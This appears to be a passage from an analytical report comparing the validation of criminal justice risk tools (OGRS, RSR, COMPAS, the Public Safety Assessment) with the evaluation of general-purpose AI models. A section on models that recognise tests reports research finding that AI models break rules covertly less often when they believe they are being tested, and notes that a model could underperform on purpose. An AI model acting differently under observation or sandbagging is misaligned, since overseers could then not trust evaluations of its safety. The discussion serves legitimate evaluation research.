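| Group | OGRS: predicted / actual | OGRS C-index | RSR: predicted / actual | RSR C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 46.0% / 40.5% | 0.77 | 0.8% / 0.6% | 0.74 |
| Men | 51.0% / 47.4% | 0.73 | 1.9% / 2.4% | 0.74 |
| Asian | 43.3% / 39.8% | 0.74 | 1.3% / 1.9% | 0.81 |
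| Black | 51.8% / 49.0% | 0.71 | 1.8% / 3.2% | 0.73 |
| Mixed | 57.2% / 53.5% | 0.71 | 2.2% / 3.9% | 0.74 |
| White | 52.8% / 48.9% | 0.73 | 1.9% / 2.2% | 0.74 |

OGRS overestimated reoffending in every group, most of all among women, and was slightly less accurate at ranking Black people and people of mixed ethnicity by risk than white people. RSR gave Black and white people nearly the same average score, but courts convicted Black people of serious offences about one and a half times as often. Craik and colleagues classed RSR's error for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity as a large miscalibration. A year later, Setchi and colleagues cited the revalidation as showing that the part of RSR that predicts serious violence still performed well. That part did perform well overall, but it underestimated the rate for Black people, predicting 1.7% when the actual rate was 2.7%.

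Some subgroup results mean very little. For men of mixed ethnicity with a sexual offending history, the contact predictor had a C-index of 0.36, which is worse than chance, but only three of the 153 men in that group reoffended.

### Reconviction as a stand-in for reoffending

One way to correct RSR's error is to raise Black people's scores to match their conviction rate. Whether that would make the tool more accurate depends on why the conviction rate is higher. If Black people on probation commit serious offences more often, perhaps because more of them live in poor and violent areas, higher scores would be more accurate. If police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a Black suspect than a white one for the same act, higher scores would build that difference into the tool. Conviction data alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it records no other outcome. Statewatch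 reports the concern that biased policing enters OASys in this way.

How closely conviction records match actual offending depends on the offence. Most killings come to police attention, so murder convictions follow the number of murders fairly closely. Police discover drug possession mainly by searching people, so a tool that predicts "any proven reoffending" partly predicts who gets searched. Confidential surveys about offending could provide a check from outside the justice system, but people on probation have good reasons not to answer truthfully.

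### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Studies of bail decisions can measure reoffending only among the defendants whom judges released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, and it can make an inaccurate tool look accurate. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same score, and that 40 of them have threatened a witness, which the tool does not record. Half of those 40 would reoffend if released, as would a fifth of the other 60. The judge hears about the threats and detains the 40. Researchers then see 12 of the 60 released defendants reoffend, and conclude that people with this score have a 20% chance of reoffending. If a court later relied on the score and released all 100 defendants, 32 would reoffend.

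Researchers cannot calculate the true rate from the released group alone, but they can compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some people the strict judges would detain. This comparison works only if judges receive cases more or less at random.

The English and Welsh study is less exposed to this problem, because nearly everyone with a sentence eventually enters the community. But about a fifth of the group returned to prison for some other reason before anyone could see whether they would commit a serious offence. Half of those returns happened within about ten weeks. Among people with likely learning disabilities, the share who returned was 38%. The C-index includes these people in the comparison until the day they return to prison. That is fair if they resemble the people who stayed in the community, but a recall to prison is often a sign that they do not.

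### Moving a tool

According to Douglas and colleagues, developers have tested most tools only on the people whose data they used to build them. A formula fits that group partly by chance, so it is usually less accurate for other groups. Douglas and colleagues also knew of no independent evaluation of OASys. Ministry of Justice analysts carried out the 2024 revalidation, so it was not independent.

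OxRec, a tool later used by the Dutch probation service, was developed using data on Swedish prisoners. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues tested it on people leaving English prisons and found that it systematically underestimated violent reoffending. After they adjusted it to English rates, it was well calibrated. With the threshold set at a 40% predicted chance of violent reoffending, it flagged 77% of the people who reoffended violently and did not flag 54% of those who didn't. Of the people it flagged, 56% reoffended violently, compared with 24% of those it did not flag. A prison service could use a tool like this to decide who should get extra help, but its predictions would be a poor reason to keep someone in prison.

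A tool can also fail in the country it was built for. OGRS is designed to score people on the day they enter the community. Craik and colleagues also ran it on everyone who was on probation on 30 June 2018, many of whom had already gone months without offending. In the middle three of its five bands, it overestimated reoffending by 13 to 17 percentage points. These people came from the same service and year as those scored on entering the community, and the only important difference was when in their sentence they were scored.

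These studies do not establish what score a particular person should have, since two tools with respectable AUCs can still rate the same person differently. Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forks Over Knives* that designers make many defensible choices, such as which outcome to predict or how to clean the data, and that different choices can change a person's score. They cite an Iowa case in which one tool rated a man named Gordon high risk for sexual reoffending and another rated him average. They propose that developers document their choices and rerun the model with the alternatives, so that a court could see whether a score of 60% might easily have been 40%.

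### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about accuracy began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. Its reporters had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

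Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score indicated a similar likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same data, but they use different measures. Northpointe used the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. ProPublica used the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and *p* is a group's base rate.

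In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N*. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

A tool might have a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people that reoffend at different rates. If 500 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 200 people who do not, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. If 300 people in the second group reoffend, the tool flags 180 of them and 120 people who do not, so the rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, PPV, but the false positive rate, which ProPublica used, is more than twice as high in the first group.

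Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same positive predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The true positive rates also differed, at 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, which further widened the gap in false positive rates.

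The tool could have equal false positive rates for both groups, but lowering the first group's rate to 17% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean flagging only 26% of that group's reoffenders instead of 60%. As with any cut-off, whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a flag leads to jail or to an offer of drug treatment.

The gap in false positives that ProPublica reported cannot by itself show that COMPAS treated anyone arbitrarily, because any imperfect tool that was equally reliable for both races would have produced a gap. The figures are still commonly used this way, as in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which treats the gap as a clear case of arbitrary interference in people's lives. Northpointe's defence also has a weakness, because it takes the base rates as given. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the Black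 people counted as reoffenders would not have been counted had they been white, and the PPVs are equal only on a distorted measure.

Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that the reporters had also mistakenly kept some reoffenders with less than two years of follow-up after their scores. This error raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive rates but lowers the PPV for both races.

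Nobody can repeat ProPublica's comparison for England and Wales from the published tables, because Craik and colleagues reported calibration and ranking for each ethnic group but not false positive rates.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

The nearest thing a general-purpose model has to a validation study is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Benchmarks check a model's answers against an answer key but don't track what happens to people who rely on the model, whereas reoffending studies compare people's scores with what later happened to them.

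Scores on these tests also go out of date quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from many fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. These results were published about 22 months apart, which is less time than a two-year reoffending study takes. Evidence on risk tools also goes out of date, but more slowly. HMPPS has already replaced RSR, and a successor to OASys was due to start its national rollout in March 2026, according to a minister's answer in *Administration of Justice* (Richards, 2025).

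If a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Badly validated risk tools have a similar weakness, because a formula looks most accurate when tested on the people its designers fitted it to. Developers can reduce the problem in benchmarks by keeping some questions secret.

### Applying measurement theory

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy, and they have methods for checking whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach applied those methods to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), using the risk of reoffending as one example. Wallach, Desai and colleagues extended the approach to language models in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025).

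They separate four levels: a broad idea, a precise definition of it, an instrument for measuring it, and the measurements themselves. In the example of the interview notes, the broad idea is "accurate notes", and the definition is that they contain no missing or distorted statements about threats, victims or addresses. The instrument would be two officers with the recording and a checklist, and the measurement would be the number of errors per interview. A service can then debate each level separately. For instance, if the officers disagree about what counts as a threat, the definition is at fault, and checking more interviews will not fix it.

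For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell real differences from chance. The reviewers also found that many benchmarks were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, but did not clearly define it.

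The interview example suggests that general-purpose models are easier to validate than their rate of replacement implies, at least for some uses. A reoffending study takes years because researchers must wait to see who reoffends. An officer can check the same afternoon whether the notes left out a threat, so the service could repeat the study each time the vendor changed the model. The obstacle is the labour needed to check enough interviews. If officers checked 150 and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service that records 10,000 interviews a year, that is up to 200 serious errors. If officers also began asking the model how likely someone was to reoffend, the service would again have to wait two years to check the answers.

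### Models that recognise a test

OGRS gives the same score whether or not anyone is studying it, but language models may behave differently when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which is higher than most risk assessment tools achieve when predicting reoffending. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

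Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues looked for covert rule-breaking, such as withholding information from a user. They altered the models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. The models broke rules less often when they believed they were being tested. Rost argues that this makes frontier models a different kind of problem from COMPAS. A court could end the secrecy of COMPAS by ordering the company to disclose its formula, but full access to a frontier model's weights would not show how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

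Suppose, for illustration, that a model misleads users in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of cases it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, which is less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this figure without bringing it closer to 10%.

Tests of what a model *can* do remain fairly reliable even if the model recognises them, because recognising a maths exam does not supply the answers, though a model could still do badly on purpose. Tests of what a model *tends* to do, such as whether it deceives people or follows its instructions, are much more vulnerable to this problem, and system cards rely on them for claims about safety. A deployer such as a probation service has an advantage over the developer because it can test the program on recordings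 of real interviews, mixed in with the day's ordinary work, which gives the model few signs that it is being tested.

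## Experiments and simulations that compare tools with people

A tool with an AUC of 0.70 could greatly improve a court's decisions or make them worse, depending on how well the judges already do. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary court that releases half its defendants. Even a weak algorithm would help if the judges released people at random, but no algorithm could improve on judges who already ranked everyone perfectly by risk.

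A risk assessment tool can be compared with judges working alone, structured professional judgement (as with OASys), a simpler formula that might need only two or three facts, or no prediction at all, such as releasing everyone charged with certain offences. A tool that outperforms unaided staff may do so because it adds a little structure, which a free checklist could also supply. If it outperforms the checklist too, its extra questions are useful. Comparing the tool with no prediction also takes into account burdens that accuracy figures leave out, such as the hours staff spend on assessments.

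### Volunteers against COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with people who had no criminal justice training. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County that listed facts such as age, sex, current charge and past offences, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

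According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the volunteers' pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pooling raised the volunteers' accuracy because about 20 of them judged each defendant and their errors partly cancelled out. Individually they averaged 62%, which is the fairer figure to compare with a single judge.

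Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, which draws on 137 pieces of information. This suggests that Broward County could have matched COMPAS's accuracy with a small printed table.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 volunteers. Dressel and Farid had told volunteers after every answer whether it was right. Lin and colleagues did this for a random subset of volunteers and gave the others no feedback. They also asked about violent offences, which are much rarer. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of predicting that nobody will be arrested again.

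| Outcome (share arrested) | Volunteers with feedback | Volunteers without | COMPAS | "Nobody" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence (48%) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Violent offence (11%) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Removing the feedback lowered the volunteers' accuracy by only two percentage points on the original task, but by 23 on violent offences. All the volunteers had instructions that repeatedly stated how rare arrests for violent offences were, but those without feedback still predicted far too many.

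COMPAS was no more accurate on violent offences than predicting that nobody would be arrested, so accuracy is a poor guide here. Lin and colleagues therefore compared rankings as well, including on data from another tool, the LSI-R, which covers factors such as work, friends and drinking. In one group of people on probation, volunteers who saw these fuller descriptions put 58% of those who later returned to custody in the riskier half of their ranking, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R put 74% there, and a formula the researchers fitted to the same facts put 80%. The extra facts improved the formula's ranking but hardly changed the volunteers'. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods*, a published comment on Dressel and Farid's study, also argues that they overlooked measures on which statistical methods do better than people.

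These experiments probably make people look better than they would be at work. Whoever writes a five-fact description has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of the job. The volunteers' task was therefore closer to structured professional judgement than to the unaided judgement of staff. A judge also hears lawyers' arguments and victims' statements and sees how the defendant behaves, and some of this will be contradictory or irrelevant. Volunteers who received feedback learned the outcomes of 50 cases in one sitting, whereas a judge may never find out what happened to the people she released. Lin and colleagues also excluded the 29% of participants who failed attention checks, but courts don't screen out inattentive decision-makers in this way.

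The design puts people at a disadvantage because the volunteers could not meet the defendants or ask them anything. If judges learn something useful in the courtroom, researchers can detect it only by studying real cases.

### The New York simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues compared real bail decisions with those an algorithm would have made. They used records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and had a judge decide whether to release them. The judges released 73.6% of them. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers' main outcome was a missed court date. They call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline figure for crime measures missed court dates.

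The researchers trained their algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, because only those defendants had a known outcome. The algorithm combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It used age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The researchers then ran it on cases they had kept out of the training data. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges had released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court.

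That result alone does not prove that the judges made mistakes, since they might have known the risk and thought jail was worse. To find out, the researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The groups heard similar cases because a defendant gets whichever judge is sitting that day. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If these two groups agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter group's additional detainees would all come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did. The rest came from across the range of risk, including people the algorithm rated low.

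This comparison avoids the selective labels problem, which is that no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers start with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known, and examine which of them a stricter judge should have detained. The stricter judges detained 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of additional people, starting with those at the highest predicted risk, would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%.

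Replacing all the judges' choices is harder to simulate, because the algorithm would also release some people whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would miss court as often as released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, they estimated in the version published in 2018 that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

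The assumption about jailed people is the weakest step, because judges may have detained them for reasons that the data do not record. The researchers therefore calculated a worst case. If *r* is the predicted risk for a group of similar defendants and *L* is the share of them whom the most lenient judges release, the worst case is that everyone else in the group would certainly miss court:

worst-case rate = *L* × *r* + (1 − *L*) × 1

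In a hypothetical group with a predicted risk of 20%, where lenient judges release 90% of people, the worst-case rate is 28%. When the researchers assumed the worst case throughout, the algorithm still cut either crime by about 14% or the number of people jailed by about 19%.

The judges may also have had aims besides court attendance, such as preventing violence, and an algorithm that ignored those aims might look better than it was. But at the same release rate, the algorithm trained on missed court dates would also have reduced arrests for violent crime by 15%. The researchers could also stop it from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, with almost no loss of benefit. They could not test every possible aim. A judge might release a mother out of mercy, for example, but their data did not cover jobs or families.

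Part of the judges' trouble seems to have been inconsistency. The researchers trained another algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions, without giving it data on who had missed court. It still did better than the judges, with roughly half the main algorithm's improvement. The imitation followed the judges' usual practice and left out whatever swayed them in a particular case, so on average, departing from that practice made the judges' decisions worse.

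The study compared the algorithm with New York judges who already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which covered such things as whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The estimates also assume that judges would always follow the algorithm, so they show what is possible rather than what a court should expect. When the researchers repeated the work on 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties, the gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people jailed.

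### Which judges, and which tool

Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with New York's judges as a group. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) reexamined the city's bail decisions more cautiously. He objects that the pooled comparison works only if all judges weigh jail against missed court dates in the same way and have equally good private information. His test examines each judge separately and lets each weigh jail against missed court dates differently, even for defendants of different races. A judge fails if, among defendants of the same race, some of those released missed court more often than those detained could have. At least 20% of the judges failed.

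In a 2022 draft, Rambachan also simulated handing these judges' decisions to an algorithm. The judges made systematic mistakes about people at the extremes of predicted risk. Automating only those decisions never gave a worse result and could be up to 20% better on a measure that combined detention with missed court dates. Automating all their decisions could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to detention and to missed court dates.

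In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's recommendations and often overrode them. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Holding the release rate constant matters because a judge could otherwise look skilful by jailing more people. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

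The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. So some judges learn useful things that a short description would leave out. But there may be very few of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group would be about six people.

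*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for a tool in everyday use, the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In the 943 cases where the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, judges required cash 25.2% of the time, while following the recommendation would have meant requiring it 36.5% of the time.

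The researchers counted it as an error to give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested, or to require cash from someone who would have done neither without it. When the tool and the judge agreed, they were right or wrong together, so only the 284 disagreements affect the comparison. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, and the researchers could see what happened. In the other 89, the judge required cash, so the researchers could only put limits on what would have happened with a signature bond. The tool made significantly more errors than the judges on both missed court dates and violent offences, and tended to produce more false positives. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it also did worse than the judges.

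These results are compatible with the New York simulation because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues let their algorithm jail no more people than the judges did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county would have received it, including a cut-off that reflects local tolerance for risk. When most defendants would behave if released, a stricter cut-off usually adds more false positives than it removes false negatives. The Public Safety Assessment could therefore rank people reasonably well and still recommend worse decisions than a judge would make. Kleinberg and colleagues also built their tool from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts. To find out whether a tool makes better decisions than its judges, a court has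 to test that tool, with the tool's own cut-off, against those judges.

### Comparators for a general-purpose model

The right comparison for a general-purpose model depends on who is making the decision. A probation service considering buying the program to write interview notes would compare its notes with the ones officers write themselves. It should also try a plain transcript, the nearest equivalent to a two-factor formula, which might be good enough. A service that already has the program needs to compare each new model with the one it replaces. A developer worried about misuse would ask what a malicious person could do with a web search instead. For a government that might block a release, the comparison is with a world without the model, which nobody can test experimentally.

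Comparing a model with professionals on a single task can be very informative. In an invented example, physicists work through 40 research calculations and a model's answers match theirs on 36, so the model appears to be right 90% of the time. If a recheck shows that the model was right and the physicists were wrong on three of the other four, and that the rest of the physicists' answers are correct, the model was right on 39, or 97.5%.

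Even a score that high would be little evidence of how well a model does other tasks. The Wisconsin study used an earlier generation of language model, and a newer one might do better, but skill at physics is no evidence that it would. The facts in the question determine the answer to a well-defined calculation, while whether a defendant will come to court also depends on things that have not happened yet.

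Human mistakes distort any test that treats human work as the answer key. If the probation service graded the program's notes against officers' notes, and an officer had missed a threat that the program recorded, the service would count the difference as the program's mistake. A fairer test would have someone listen to the recording and settle each disagreement without knowing which version came from the officer. Bail studies avoid part of this problem because they check predictions against what defendants did rather than what judges expected.

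### Marginal risk

Developers concerned about misuse often ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If 2 in 100 attempts at a crime would succeed with web search alone, and 3 in 100 with web search and the model, the marginal risk is 1 in 100.

Developers can estimate how much a model helps people by running an experiment. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 biologists and biology students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but either difference could have been due to chance. In a similar test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with Claude Opus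 4 and 25% with the internet alone. Both models are now old, and internet access is no longer a stable baseline because search engines return AI-written answers. Unless researchers block the internet-only group from using AI, they are comparing a new model with an older one.

Developers build similar comparisons into their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework concentrates on "net new" dangers, meaning those that people could not have caused in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, using tools other than frontier AI (for example, those available in 2021). The framework also allows OpenAI to compare itself with rivals and relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI commits to confirming first that the danger has really changed, announcing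 the decision, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic also took account of its rivals when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might determine how fast AI development proceeds.

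Critics can reasonably object that comparing new models with rivals' models lets all developers' standards fall together. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous company's model did. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the attack would be more than twice as likely to succeed. Developers would see the whole increase if they compared their models with the tools of 2021 instead of the latest rival.

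The developers' argument is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally dangerous model. Nobody can recall published weights, so strict safeguards on a second model would stop few attackers and still inconvenience honest users. The argument is much weaker when the rival runs its model as an online service, because the rival could still fix the fault, and a second unprotected model would make that fix less useful. OpenAI's conditions address some of this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

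The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets stricter terms for comparison. A developer can skip some of the assessment of a new model by showing that it is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code was published, and the developer must know enough about how it works, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. These conditions make it difficult to justify each model by comparing it with the one before, although the exception for older models allows some reference models that nobody assessed under the code.

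Risk assessment tools are open to the same objection. If overworked probation officers start making worse judgements, a mediocre tool becomes easier to justify even though it has not improved. Douglas and colleagues therefore hold that a tool's absolute accuracy matters as well as its accuracy relative to the alternatives. For the interview notes, a service could require the program to miss fewer threats than its officers do, and also set a fixed limit on missed threats per thousand interviews, however badly the officers perform.

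## Trials and before-and-after studies of tools in use

A tool can rank defendants by risk better than judges do and still change nothing, because judges may ignore it or already agree with it. It can also change decisions without changing how many people miss court or commit crimes. Researchers therefore study whether decisions and their results differ when staff have the tool, in addition to measuring its accuracy and comparing it with people.

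Laboratory studies suggest that a tool's advice has a modest effect on people's predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one experiment in which participants changed only 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence from a working court comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which introduced the Public Safety Assessment in 2017 and began testing it a month later. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions, although American researchers had tested simpler bail guidelines decades earlier.

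A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the court commissioner, who acts as the judge at these hearings, a printout in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The printout showed the tool's scores, its recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into, because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up. In both groups the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

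The first results cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year.

| Commissioner's decision | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, where the tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 70% of the time when the commissioner had not seen them. Providing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who had the tool followed it.

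Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving judges a risk assessment tool's recommendations did not significantly change the rate of errors, either overall or for any racial group or sex they examined. One such error is unnecessary cash bail. Nobody can observe it directly, but random assignment lets researchers compare how often it happens in two groups. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 defendants the same unknown number would behave well on a signature bond. If 560 people in one group receive a signature bond and behave well, and 570 in the other do, then the second group has ten fewer people who paid or stayed in jail needlessly, whatever the unknown number is.

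### What the trial could detect

A finding of no difference is informative only if the trial could have found one. As a rule of thumb, a trial with *n* cases in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of people who have the outcome. About a quarter of the 1,891 people were arrested again, so the trial could reliably detect a change of between five and six percentage points, for example from 25% to 19%. It would probably have missed a fall to 23%, which a county might well care about.

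In the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that, with 2,262 arrests, they could not rule out a 3.5-percentage-point rise or fall in the share of people who missed court, or a ten-day cut in the average time spent in jail. The trial had reasonable power to detect only large effects, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it "reasonably powered".

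The final results are more informative, because they use all 30 months of cases and follow people for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the printout moved decisions towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, it reduced the share given a signature bond from 58% to 45%, and most of those not given one got bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the printout group were arrested for a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes an extended dataset from the trial that covers 4,445 people. A trial of that size could detect a change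 of just under four percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

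A bigger trial would hardly have helped if the 5% figure is right. If the printout changed 5.6% of decisions and 5% of the people affected responded to the change, outcomes would differ in about 0.28% of cases. Detecting a difference that small would have required about 375,000 cases in each group, and the two groups together would have outnumbered Dane County's residents.

The trial also did not establish which part of the printout mattered. One commissioner told the researchers that he paid little attention to the warning flag for violence. Yet the printout reduced signature bonds by about 15 percentage points among people with the flag. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the printout may have made long criminal records easier to see. If so, a clear list of past convictions might have had the same effect without any score.

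### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. The researchers assigned each person, rather than each case, to a group, so someone arrested three times stayed in the same group.

Judges in Utah were harsher than the tool, whereas the Dane County commissioner was more lenient. The Utah judges set cash bail where the tool recommended release in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see the recommendation and 46.1% when they could. Among only the cases where the tool recommended release, the shares were about 80% and 72%. Multiplying the published rates gives rearrest rates of about 16% without the tool and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

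The researchers use the trial to argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. They divide defendants into four types: those who would not reoffend whatever the judge did, those whom bail would stop from reoffending, those who would reoffend only if the judge set bail (perhaps because they lost a job while in jail), and those who would reoffend either way. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know whether bail would stop a defendant from reoffending, but a risk score predicts what happens without bail, so it gives the same high rating to someone whom bail would stop and someone whom it would not.

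### Kentucky, Virginia and other natural experiments

Most courts that adopt a tool do not randomise its use, so researchers compare decisions before and after its adoption. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment in June 2011. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. It is hard to attribute such a large jump, straight after the law changed, to anything else. However, more than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits.

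A Texas county put its tool into use overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare people whose cases fell just before and just after the change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months, so a six-week pilot would have shown the improvements but not that they were temporary.

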